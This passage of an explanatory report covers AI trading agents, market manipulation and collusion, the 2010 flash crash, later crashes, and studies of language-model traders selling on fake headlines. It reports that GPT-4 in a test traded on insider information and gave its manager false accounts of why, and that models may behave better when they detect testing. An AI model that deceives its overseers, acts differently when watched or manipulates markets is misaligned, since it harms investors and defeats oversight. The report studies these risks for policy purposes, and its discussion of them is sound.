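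This was insider trading and not manipulation, but it does show a model breaking a rule that it could state correctly. The researchers had designed the pressure and the temptation, and the test can't reveal how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also several generations old. Newer models are much more capable and have had different training, so its results are no guide to how often they would make the same choice. (Experiments with simulated crowds of language-model traders mostly address something else, namely whether many agents respond to the same news alike.)

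### Whether the results would hold in a real market

Experiments on people always raise doubts about external validity, or whether subjects behave in real life as they do in the laboratory. Goldstein argues that this is much less of a problem with AI trading programs, because they "do not know the difference between the two", and concludes that the results are quite credible as evidence about real markets.

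He is right about the programs themselves. A Q-learning program with a given table takes the same action in a given state, whether or not the money is real. But external validity also depends on whether the real market resembles the simulated one, and the experiments are much weaker evidence of that. In the first paper, Goldstein and his co-authors are more cautious and call it a qualitative proof of concept.

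One difficulty is how long the training takes. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one decision a second during New York trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years, and 50 billion would take about 8,500. A firm could train its program much faster in a simulator, and the economists' largest experiments took only about six hours on a cluster of 400 processor cores. But the program would then have learned to coordinate with a simulated partner, while a real rival would run different software and change it regularly.

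The other participants were also easy to exploit. The investors who ignored news kept following the same rule, however much they lost. The market maker did adapt, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 rounds. The collusion also survived when the economists gave the market maker its own Q-learning program. But no rival firm could enter the market, and no regulator examined the trades. A fine would reduce the reward and so change what a program learns. The program might also learn to manipulate in ways the regulator doesn't notice.

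The economists deliberately restricted what their programs could see. When they added longer histories of prices or orders, collusion through price triggers became stronger. Real trading systems have far more information than that, so a simulated market with simple programs could understate the risk in some respects while overstating it in others.

Goldstein's argument does not apply to language models. These models sometimes detect that they are being tested and mention it in their reasoning, and they may behave better as a result. The gap between their behavior in the laboratory and in real life is much like the gap for human subjects.

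The experiments therefore show that profit-seeking programs can learn to collude and to manipulate, and that certain conditions, such as strong positive-feedback trading, help them do so. They give no basis for estimating how often this will happen on a real exchange or how large the effects would be.

### The Bank of England's warnings

British officials raised the possibility before much of this evidence existed. In a May 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee described a thought experiment about "deep trading agents", neural networks that would choose and carry out trading strategies themselves. He was concerned that they could make markets more brittle and more closely correlated, and that their incentives could diverge from the public interest. He argued for close monitoring and control.

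The committee followed in April 2025 with the warning, described earlier, about models that learn to profit from market stress. The closest experiment is the downward version of the planning programs' scheme. It differs slightly because those programs profited from traders who chase prices, while the committee meant profit from the turmoil itself.

Hall said in October 2025 that there was no sign yet of a systemic risk. The tone became more urgent in 2026. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that autonomous agents might require new regulation, according to *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026). In November, Hall gave the warning about collusion and liquidity that Jakubowski reported. The committee's own assessment that month considered what happens when agents at different institutions interact, according to Business Quarter.

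Hall's two later statements are compatible, because the first was about the situation at the time and the second was about what agents could do. The October 2026 survey showed that few firms had handed trading over to agents in the meantime.

### Whose intent counts

The usual requirement to prove intent is hard to apply to an AI agent. American law, for instance, defines spoofing in futures markets as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. When a person designs the strategy, investigators can often find evidence of intent in that person's instructions. In 2015, at the first criminal trial under the spoofing law, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy.

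When an agent discovers spoofing by trial and error, there is no such request. The owner asked for profit and the developer wrote a general learning method, so both could truthfully say that they did not intend to create a false price. The agent cannot stand trial, and if it is a Q-learning program, it is a table of numbers, none of which represents a wish to mislead anyone.

Collusion raises the same difficulty. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or evidence of intent, because they assumed people could not keep a cartel going without them. The simulated programs colluded without either, and Goldstein suggests that the rules may have to change.

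Even with complete access to an AI agent, a court may be unable to establish what the agent was trying to do. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that advanced agents represent the world so differently from people that nobody can fully express their objectives in human terms or verify them from outside. A language model's explanation of its trades doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation may be false, as GPT-4's reports to its manager were.

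One proposal is to judge trades by their effects instead of the trader's intent. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already does this to a large extent. It prohibits trades and orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, with an exception for people who traded for legitimate reasons and in line with accepted market practice. A regulator can apply this to an agent's orders without knowing what anyone was thinking. But honest trades move prices too, as the fund's sale of 700 shares did. A rule based on effects therefore still has to consider the trader's reasons through the exception, and a self-taught agent may not have any that a court could recognize.

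Another approach is to hold a firm liable if it was careless, for example if it deployed an agent without testing it for manipulation or ignored signs that it was manipulating. Mizuta recommends something similar, that regulators require the builders of such systems to prevent manipulation. Liability for carelessness would also correct a bad incentive in the present rules, under which a firm that never asks how its agent makes money may be legally safer than one that investigates. But if a careful firm's agent manipulated the market anyway, the firm would owe nothing, and the people who traded at false prices would bear the loss.

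Strict liability would close that gap by making the firm pay for the harm its agent causes, however careful the firm was. The firm controls the agent and keeps the profits, so it is reasonable to make it bear the risk. Courts would still need a way to tell manipulation from ordinary price impact, and if they misjudged the difference, market makers might offer less liquidity to avoid being sued. A kill switch, which lets a firm or exchange shut an agent down, limits the damage but doesn't settle who should pay for it.

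The last section suggested asking whether a trade would still make sense if it had no effect on the price. That is only a thought experiment for a human trader, but an investigator could test an AI agent by running a copy in a simulated market where its orders don't move prices, or by removing its linked options position, and checking whether it still places the same orders. Dou and colleagues did something similar when they hid the previous price from their programs and the extra profit vanished. In a real case, the firm would have to preserve the exact version of the agent that traded and the data it saw. The simulation would also have to be realistic enough for a change in the agent's behavior to be informative about a real market, and a firm accused of manipulation would have an incentive to argue that the simulation was unrealistic.

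## Flash crashes and why prices came back

Simulated markets can show what AI traders learn, but not how soon a real market recovers from a sudden fall. The best evidence on recovery comes from flash crashes, in which prices plunge and then quickly regain most or all of the loss. Most began by accident, although a manipulator was active on the day of the most famous one.

In a lasting crash, such as the one in October 1987, prices drop steeply and stay down for months or years. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, did not regain its 1987 peak until August 1989. A correction is a slower fall of at least 10% from a recent high. It usually happens because investors have decided that assets were too expensive, so there is no particular reason for prices to recover. A mistaken order can cause a flash crash, or it can pass unnoticed because plenty of buyers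 are waiting.

Nobody can confidently tell a flash crash from a lasting one until afterwards, because the price chart at the bottom of a flash crash looks just like the start of a lasting crash. Traders have to decide whether to buy without knowing which kind they are in.

### May 6, 2010, minute by minute

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the flash crash of May 6, 2010, from trading records. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings. Times below are in New York time.

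Investors were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow was down about 2.5%. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000. Since early morning, standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The regulators did not name the company, but others later identified it as Waddell & Reed. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had used several programs and some manual trading, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to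 sell.

Matching sales to trading volume normally stops a big seller from overwhelming the market, because heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. It fails when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders then resell contracts to each other until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyers have arrived.

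High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This kept the prices in line with each other but passed the selling on to the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. They also traded rapidly with each other and everyone else, and accounted for a third of all volume. The mutual fund company's program sold faster as volume rose. The E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes, and SPY fell by about the same amount.

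The worst 15 seconds began at 2:45:13. High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. Standing orders to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that by 2:55 it had returned to its level before the plunge.

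The mutual fund company was still selling during most of this recovery. Its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, so it sold more in the six minutes after the pause than in the 13 minutes before it. The price rose rapidly despite this selling because enough people now wanted to buy.

Individual shares had a second crisis as the E-mini began to recover. Many market makers had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. They had to find out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel their trades, and how much they had already lost. Some told the regulators they feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some offered worse prices, and a significant number stopped trading altogether.

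The fall set off many stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level. With so few buyers left, some of these orders traded against stub quotes, which are absurd prices, such as one cent, that market makers posted because the rules required them always to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges canceled these trades that evening.

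Such trades were a small part of the total. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. But those trades stood, and a 9% loss is large for someone who sold at 2:46 and could have recovered the money by waiting until 3:00. At its lowest, the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. It finished 348 points down because worries about Greece remained.

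### What made prices fall so far

The regulators put most weight on the mutual fund company's program, but its sale was fairly small. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate it at about 1.5% of an average day's trading. A common rule of thumb is that selling 1% of all shares lowers the price by 1%, so the program should have lowered prices by just 0.03%.

Kyle and Obizhaeva think this rule is badly wrong for very active markets. In their theory, price impact depends on how quickly new decisions to buy and sell arrive, and they arrive about 225 times as fast in the overall stock market as in a less liquid individual share. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a day's volume in such a share every day for 225 days. This raises the predicted fall to 0.61%, which is still about an eighth of the actual 5.12%.

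They suggest that the speed of the sale made the difference, since their prediction ignores speed. In another of their cases, three days after the 1987 crash, a seller whom the press identified as the investor George Soros sold index futures rapidly at the opening of trading. The theory predicts a fall of about 6%, but the price fell 22% and recovered within minutes. In January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions over several days, the predicted and actual falls were much closer, at 10.8% and 9.4%. The three cases fit the idea that a rushed sale pushes the price further and that much of the extra fall is temporary, though they are too few to establish a rule.

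The other explanation is that liquidity disappeared. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found little sign that high-frequency traders withdrew or otherwise changed their behavior. The economists had records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and a larger group of slower accounts as market makers. The relationship between the high-frequency traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the previous days.

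The high-frequency firms' heavy trading had made the market look more liquid than it was, because these firms never hold many contracts at once. Their combined holding did not exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers' did not exceed 1,500, while the mutual fund company alone was selling 75,000. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, some long-term investors sold 80,000 contracts while others bought only 50,000. Arbitrageurs and other traders who hold positions for longer than the high-frequency firms bought most of the remaining 30,000.

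Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, add that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally a large seller of E-minis indirectly reaches buyers in the whole stock market, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell shares. When they stop, the seller has to rely on buyers in the futures market. They explained on INSEAD Knowledge that prices in different markets diverged just before the crash, and that the first shares affected were the first to crash. They call the evidence suggestive, because a fast enough fall could also make arbitrageurs stop.

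These explanations fit together, and none of them requires anyone to have wanted a crash. A rushed sale came when traders were nervous and there were few standing orders. The firms that normally pass contracts from sellers to buyers soon held as many as they were willing to hold, and the arbitrageurs who could have brought in more buyers stopped trading.

### How much of it was Sarao's doing

American authorities added another cause in April 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, the British trader, with spoofing the E-mini. He used a program that placed several large sell orders a few price steps above the lowest-priced sell order. As the price moved, the program moved the orders too, so they always gave the impression of heavy selling but almost never traded.

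In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and one of spoofing. The spoofing count concerned a day in March 2014, but in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) he also admitted using false orders extensively on May 6, 2010. He made at least $12.9 million from the scheme, which ran from 2009 to 2014.

According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program ran for nearly four and a half hours on the day of the crash and changed its orders more than 81,000 times, while only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and more than $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of the sell orders in the book. In a settlement with the CFTC, Sarao agreed to pay more than $38 million and accepted a permanent trading ban.

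Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. The court order says that this imbalance contributed to a loss of liquidity, which contributed to the crash along with other events. Neither the admission nor the order estimates how much of the fall he caused. The admission is also weak evidence about causes, because he made it in a settlement and could not know what other traders would have done without him.

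The timing could support either side. Sarao canceled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. If false sell orders were holding the price down, removing them should have eased the fall. But the orders had been in the book for hours and may already have discouraged buyers.

To measure the effect of Sarao's orders, Aldrich and his co-authors examined how the price moved after sell orders built up in the part of the order book he used, on 34 trading days between April 2010 and August 2011. They estimated that 2,400 extra contracts, the size of his usual set of orders, lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent) over the next five seconds. The fall on May 6 was about 500 basis points, some 37,000 times as large. The estimated effect was still tiny when measured over two minutes.

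They also found similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May when the market didn't crash. In *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* (Peterson, 2015), the agricultural economist Paul Peterson looked at eight days for which prosecutors had given full details. He calculated that on most of them Sarao made about $12.50 or less per contract, which is the smallest amount by which the price of an E-mini can change.

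These estimates don't fully clear Sarao. An average over 34 mostly ordinary days is weak evidence about a day when buyers were already leaving, and two minutes is a short window for measuring the effect of orders that stayed for hours. Aldrich and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out that some trading programs watched that part of the book and drew other traders out of the market. Even so, the evidence suggests that Sarao was at most a minor cause and that the market could have crashed without him. He also doesn't seem to have been trying to crash it, since his scheme needed small, frequent price movements and a market that still worked the next day.

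### Five later cases

| Event | Trigger | Depth | Time to the extreme | Recovery | Who lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government bonds, October 15, 2014 | None found | 10-year yield fell 0.16 percentage points, so prices jumped | 6 minutes | Nearly complete in 6 more minutes | Those who bought near the top |
| US shares, August 24, 2015 | Fears about China, then a disorderly opening | S&P 500 fund down 7.8% from the previous close | 5 minutes after the opening | Above its opening price 5 minutes later, but closed 4.2% down | Those who sold in the first minutes |
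| Sterling, October 7, 2016 | No single cause; very thin trading | About 9% against the dollar | About a minute | Most of it in about 10 minutes | Those who sold near the low, often through automatic orders |
| Nordic shares, May 2, 2022 | A Citigroup trader's typing error | About 8% in Stockholm | About 5 minutes | Most of it within minutes | Citigroup, and those who sold near the low |
| Cryptocurrencies, October 10, 2025 | A threat of new US tariffs on China | Bitcoin down about 14% on the day; many smaller coins more than half | About half an hour for the steepest part | Partial, and later reversed | Investors who had borrowed to buy |

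In the 2014 flash crash, prices leapt and then fell back, the reverse of the usual pattern. It is also the most puzzling case, because the American government bond market is the most liquid of its kind and the only notable news that day was a slightly disappointing report on retail sales, more than an hour earlier. Five official bodies examined confidential trading records and found no single cause, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Chaboud, Haynes and colleagues give the timing of the rise and reversal in a presentation of the report.

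Trading never stopped, and volume reached a record, but the number of orders in the book had fallen sharply in the previous hour. Banks that deal in bonds quoted worse prices, and for a while offered almost nothing for sale. Fast trading firms kept quoting good prices, but for smaller amounts. That day and in the weeks before, some investors had also been buying bonds to close leveraged bets against them. None of this suggests manipulation, but it shows that investigators can have the trading records of the main markets and still be unable to say what started a large price movement, which would be a problem if someone had started one deliberately.

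The August 2015 case combined real news with a trading failure. Global markets were falling because investors feared a sharp slowdown in China, and the S&P 500 fund opened 5.2% below its previous close. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces SEC staff research, reports that more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 fell at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes.

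Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late that morning. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold many shares. Such a fund is hard to value when the shares it holds aren't trading, so arbitrageurs had little information to trade on. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, traced the halts to a surge in volume combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. The rebound reversed the part of the fall that came from this confusion, but not the part that came from China.

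Sterling fell just after midnight in London, when British and American dealers had gone home and the Asian trading day was only beginning. The CME paused trading in sterling futures, as it had with the E-mini in 2010, but this time the pause seems to have made the fall worse. Some dealers used the futures price to set their own, and they stopped quoting when that price disappeared.

In the 2022 case, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million worth of shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a program designed to sell it over the day. The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader canceled the order. Trading was lighter than usual because British markets were closed for a holiday. Prices fell most in Stockholm. Citigroup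 lost about $48 million on the trades and later paid British regulators fines of nearly £62 million.

Cryptocurrencies are the exception in the table because their recovery was incomplete and did not last. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many crypto traders had borrowed heavily, and exchanges sell a borrower's holdings automatically, within seconds, rather than waiting for the borrower to answer a margin call. In about a day, exchanges closed some $19 billion of leveraged positions, a figure that includes the borrowed money and is therefore larger than the traders' losses. Some exchanges also ran out of buyers for these positions and forcibly closed the profitable bets on the other side.

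Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000 on October 10 and was back at roughly $115,000 a few days later. By late November it was below $85,000. The later fall had other causes too, so it is hard to know how much of it the crash caused. But somebody who bought at the bottom on October 10 and held until late November lost money, whereas somebody who bought E-minis at 2:45 on May 6, 2010 had a large gain ten minutes later.

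### A market that recovered and a firm that did not

On August 1, 2012, the American market maker Knight Capital began trading with new software that it had installed on only seven of its eight servers. The old software on the eighth server contained a function that Knight had stopped using years before, and the day's orders accidentally switched it on. The function was supposed to break a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when the order was complete, but it could no longer tell when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

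Some of those shares moved by more than 10%, then returned to normal prices. Knight was left with unintended positions: $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and $3.15 billion it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million closing them. Its own share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. A group of investors rescued it with $400 million in return for most of the company, and a competitor, Getco, took it over the following year.

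Knight's losses were so large because prices recovered. It had bought shares at prices its own orders had pushed up, and sold others at prices its own orders had pushed down. Had prices stayed there, it could have closed its positions at a much smaller loss. A manipulator without followers loses money in the same way, though Knight did so by accident and on a huge scale. The firms on the other side of the trades gained much of what Knight lost, so a summary of the day's share prices would show almost no sign that one of the country's biggest market makers had nearly gone bankrupt.

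### What a rebound needs

Prices came back fastest when the underlying value of the assets hadn't changed. American companies were worth about as much at 2:45 p.m. on May 6, 2010 as they had been at 2:30, and a typing error in London didn't reduce the value of Nordic companies. When there was news, as in August 2015, prices recovered only to the level the news justified.

Buyers must also be able to tell that the value hasn't changed. Suppose a share worth $100 suddenly falls to $92. If nothing has happened, it is still worth $100, but if there is bad news that the buyer hasn't heard, it is worth only $85. Buying makes sense on average if the chance of bad news is less than (100 − 92) ÷ (100 − 85), or about 53%. At $96, the chance would have to be below about 27%. A deeper fall should therefore attract more buyers, but it may also convince them that something terrible has happened, as some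 market makers feared in 2010. Prices can then keep falling until people have had time to check.

The second condition is that the people who see a bargain have the money to buy it. In 2010, long-term sellers sold 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Those contracts were worth about $1.6 billion, a small amount for the American stock market, but attracting enough money to buy them still took several minutes. For roughly three minutes during the recovery, SPY cost noticeably more than the matching futures, a difference that arbitrageurs would normally eliminate almost instantly. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that the arbitrageurs had reached the limits on how much they could hold, and that prices came back into line only when new traders arrived. A fall that needed a hundred times as much money would have taken far longer to reverse.

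Prices also recover much more easily when few people are forced to sell. Stop-loss orders forced some sales in 2010, but the episode lasted less than half an hour, ending before most lenders would have made margin calls. A fall that lasts until the evening is more dangerous because those calls can set off more selling the next day. Cryptocurrency exchanges give borrowers no such delay, which helps to explain why a half-hour fall did so much damage in October 2025.

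Finally, exchanges have to keep working, so that buyers can find sellers and trust the prices they see. The E-mini began to recover straight after the five-second pause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, told Congress that the pause had helped, and that shares, which had no such pause, went on falling. Aldrich and colleagues tentatively offer another explanation. Reports of some SPY trades had been arriving later and later, with delays of up to 90 seconds, so traders were seeing old prices mixed in with new ones. Just before the recovery, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and traders may have returned because they could see which prices were current. Both explanations may be right, since the pause could have given the reporting system a chance to catch up.

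## False news and AI traders that react alike

When a price suddenly falls, traders look for news to explain it. Sometimes the news is false, and sometimes somebody planted it to cause the fall.

A false report can move a price for far less money than trading can, because other people do the trading. Its author doesn't need to make large sales to get others to sell, because the number of people who believe the report doesn't depend on the size of those sales.

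Suppose again that every million shares sold lowers the price by $1. A trader who sells 10,000 shares short lowers the price by one cent, which nobody will notice. If the trader then publishes a false report that makes others sell 5 million shares, the price falls by $5 and the trader gains $50,000. To cause the same fall by trading, the trader would have to sell 5 million shares, worth nearly $500 million.

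### Four false reports

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give the dollar losses for the first two cases in this table.

| Date | False report | Price movement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2000 | A press release saying that the chief executive of Emulex, a maker of network equipment, had resigned and that the SEC was investigating | Shares fell about 60%, or $2.2 billion | 16 minutes to the low; most of the loss reversed that day |
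| April 23, 2013 | A tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account saying that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama | S&P 500 fell about 1%, or $136 billion | Down and back within minutes |
| May 22, 2023 | A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon | Dow fell about 0.25% | Down and back in about 7 minutes |
| April 7, 2025 | A headline saying that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs for every country except China | S&P 500 gained more than $2 trillion | About 10 minutes up; most of the gain gone within half an hour |

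Only the Emulex hoax was clearly an attempt to make money. Its author, Mark Jakob, had a losing short position in the company and had once worked for the service that distributed the release. He made about $241,000, most of it by buying shares near the bottom and selling them after the price recovered. Prosecutors said investors who sold during the fall lost about $110 million, and Jakob went to prison.

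Hackers who supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility for the 2013 attack. The tariff headline probably began with an honest misreading of a television interview. Two days later, Trump announced a pause much like the one in the headline, and the S&P 500 rose 9.5%.

Prices recovered quickly in all four cases because somebody could quickly refute the report. The White House was visibly intact, and Emulex could deny that its chief executive had resigned. A claim that takes days to check, such as a rumor of hidden losses at a bank, could do more damage.

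### Why it matters if traders are alike

If investors judge news independently, some will misread it, but their mistakes partly cancel out. Shared mistakes don't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this as a formula. They divide each trader's order into a part that responds to the gap between price and value, and a leftover part that reflects everything else. For N traders whose leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average leftover is

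(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. To measure both, the researchers gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The variance for a single model was 0.021, and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight independent models would cut the variance to about 0.003, but averaging eight models this similar cuts it only to about 0.011. No matter how many of these models trade, their average varies at least as much as the average of about two independent traders.

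More capable models were more alike, and whether the same company had built them made no significant difference. If that is right, buying models from several suppliers offers less protection than one might hope. But the result rests on 21 pairs from seven models, and because the pairs overlap, the statistical test probably overstates the result's certainty.

Other studies also suggest that AI traders react alike. Wang and Saxena cite one in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that language models gave matching trading signals even when asked separately. It also cites evidence from real markets that trading in hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch.

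When traders react alike, even one who doubts a report can also have good reason to sell. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model investors who must sell or stay invested after a shock, with a crisis if the fraction who sell exceeds the system's resilience. Each investor has some private information and sees a public report. When the report is much more precise than the private information, everyone relies on it and knows that the others do too. Staying invested is costly if the others sell, even for an investor who doubts the report. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to give public information more weight because the systems share data and designs. They conclude that even a small, coordinated false report could set off a crisis.

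Speed makes this worse in their model. A crisis happens when resilience is below (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ], where c is the cost of staying, b is the payoff if there is no crisis, μ is the share of AI investors, and p is a human investor's chance of getting out in time. If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, the threshold is 0.3 with only human investors and 0.5 with only AI. A system with a resilience of 0.4 would have a crisis only in the second case. The model shows the direction of the effect, but its size depends on numbers nobody has measured.

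### Fifteen designs for AI traders

Wang and Saxena, computer scientists at Texas A&M University, rated how well 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models would cope with market stress and attacks. The best-known design, TradingAgents, has more than 100,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

None of the 15 papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, which in TradingAgents takes at least four minutes to reach a decision. None describes a system that both records where a piece of news came from and checks it against a second source. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of it enforces a loss or position limit independently of the language model.

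These ratings are based on what the papers describe, and a company that used one of the designs might add the missing safeguards. The published code doesn't include a connection to a broker. The scoring also involved judgment, since a language model's parallel assessment differed from the human ratings on 53% of the individual ratings.

### What three models did with a fake headline

The researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in one company and could buy, sell or hold. They showed it recent prices and its profit or loss, and in half of the cases they added an unsourced headline saying the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They varied the price change, the company, and whether the position was already losing money, and asked each model about each combination three times.

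DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold their whole position. Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

All three also sold everything when given a reconstruction of the Emulex release. DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold when given the 2013 tweet or the Pentagon report, while Luna almost always held and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. For this test, Obama's name in the tweet had to be replaced with "the President". Given the original wording, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the news a hoax. It had apparently memorized the event, which wouldn't help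 it detect a new hoax.

### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

Next, the researchers simulated a market with hundreds of agents that traded the way the three models had. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times. The market had one asset, always worth $100, and value traders who bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

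The researchers tried three shocks: the fake headline, a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes. They chose the last to cause a fall like that of May 2010. The table shows the deepest fall in each run, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
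| Smaller sale | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Larger sale | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

After the headline, the price fell by at least 5% in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they followed. With DeepSeek, a fall that large occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents and 92% of runs with 200. In one run, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents reached their decisions, dropped to about $91, and recovered within minutes. The investors who owned the agents lost 5.2% of their holdings on average. Someone who had sold short before posting the headline would have profited without breaking into any agent.

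The two sales involved no false news. DeepSeek's agents made both falls worse because they sold when prices dropped, like the positive-feedback traders described earlier. Luna's agents ignored prices and had no effect on either fall.

### How much depends on selling everything at once

The 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, the same number as in the smaller sale, yet the headline caused a fall almost four times as deep because of the timing of the orders. The smaller sale put 200 shares a second on the market, and value traders buy that many a second when the price is $2.50 below $100, which is close to the 2.6% fall in the table. About 14 in 15 agents received the headline. If they all sold within four minutes, they would put about 467 shares a second on the market. Spread evenly, those orders would lower the price by $5.80. But they arrived in blocks of 300 shares that sometimes bunched together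 by chance, which probably explains most of the remaining fall.

A crash takes fewer agents when they sell everything in one order. With 200 agents, around 90% of runs crashed when each sale was a single order, around 15% when it was split into two, and none when it was split into four. With 400 agents, every run crashed even when sales were split.

At that size, acting within the same few minutes mattered more. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. This setting is more realistic because owners of real agents would choose their own schedules.

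The other checks mostly changed how many agents a crash required. If only half the agents saw the headline, or if there were twice as many value traders, 200 agents never caused a crash, but 400 always did. The results were nearly the same when the researchers told the agents to act as five different kinds of investor, some of whom held on to their shares. In a separate check, Luna made each decision live, seeing prices its own agents had already moved, and the market crashed as often as before.

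Market depth matters more than any of these. The simulated market is about as liquid as a thinly traded share, and in a market ten times deeper, it took about 3,000 agents to cause a crash reliably. Unlike many real agents, the simulated ones also had only one headline and no way to look for confirmation. But the recovery was built into the simulation, because the value traders always knew that the asset was worth $100 and never ran out of money. The simulation therefore can't show whether a real market would recover from such a hoax.

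When the agents confirmed the headline with a second source, the market didn't crash, but if the check failed for half of the 400 agents, it still crashed in 88% of runs. Freezing the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall reduced the average drop from 9.6% to 1.1%. The trading pause that American exchanges use for large shares never started after the fake headline. With stop-loss orders set at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of sales triggered the next.

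### Models that herd less than people

An experiment at the Federal Reserve gave a much more reassuring result. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had four language models play a trading game that 32 finance professionals had played in an earlier study. According to Hansen's slides, traders act one after another on an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader can see what earlier traders did and receives a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time.

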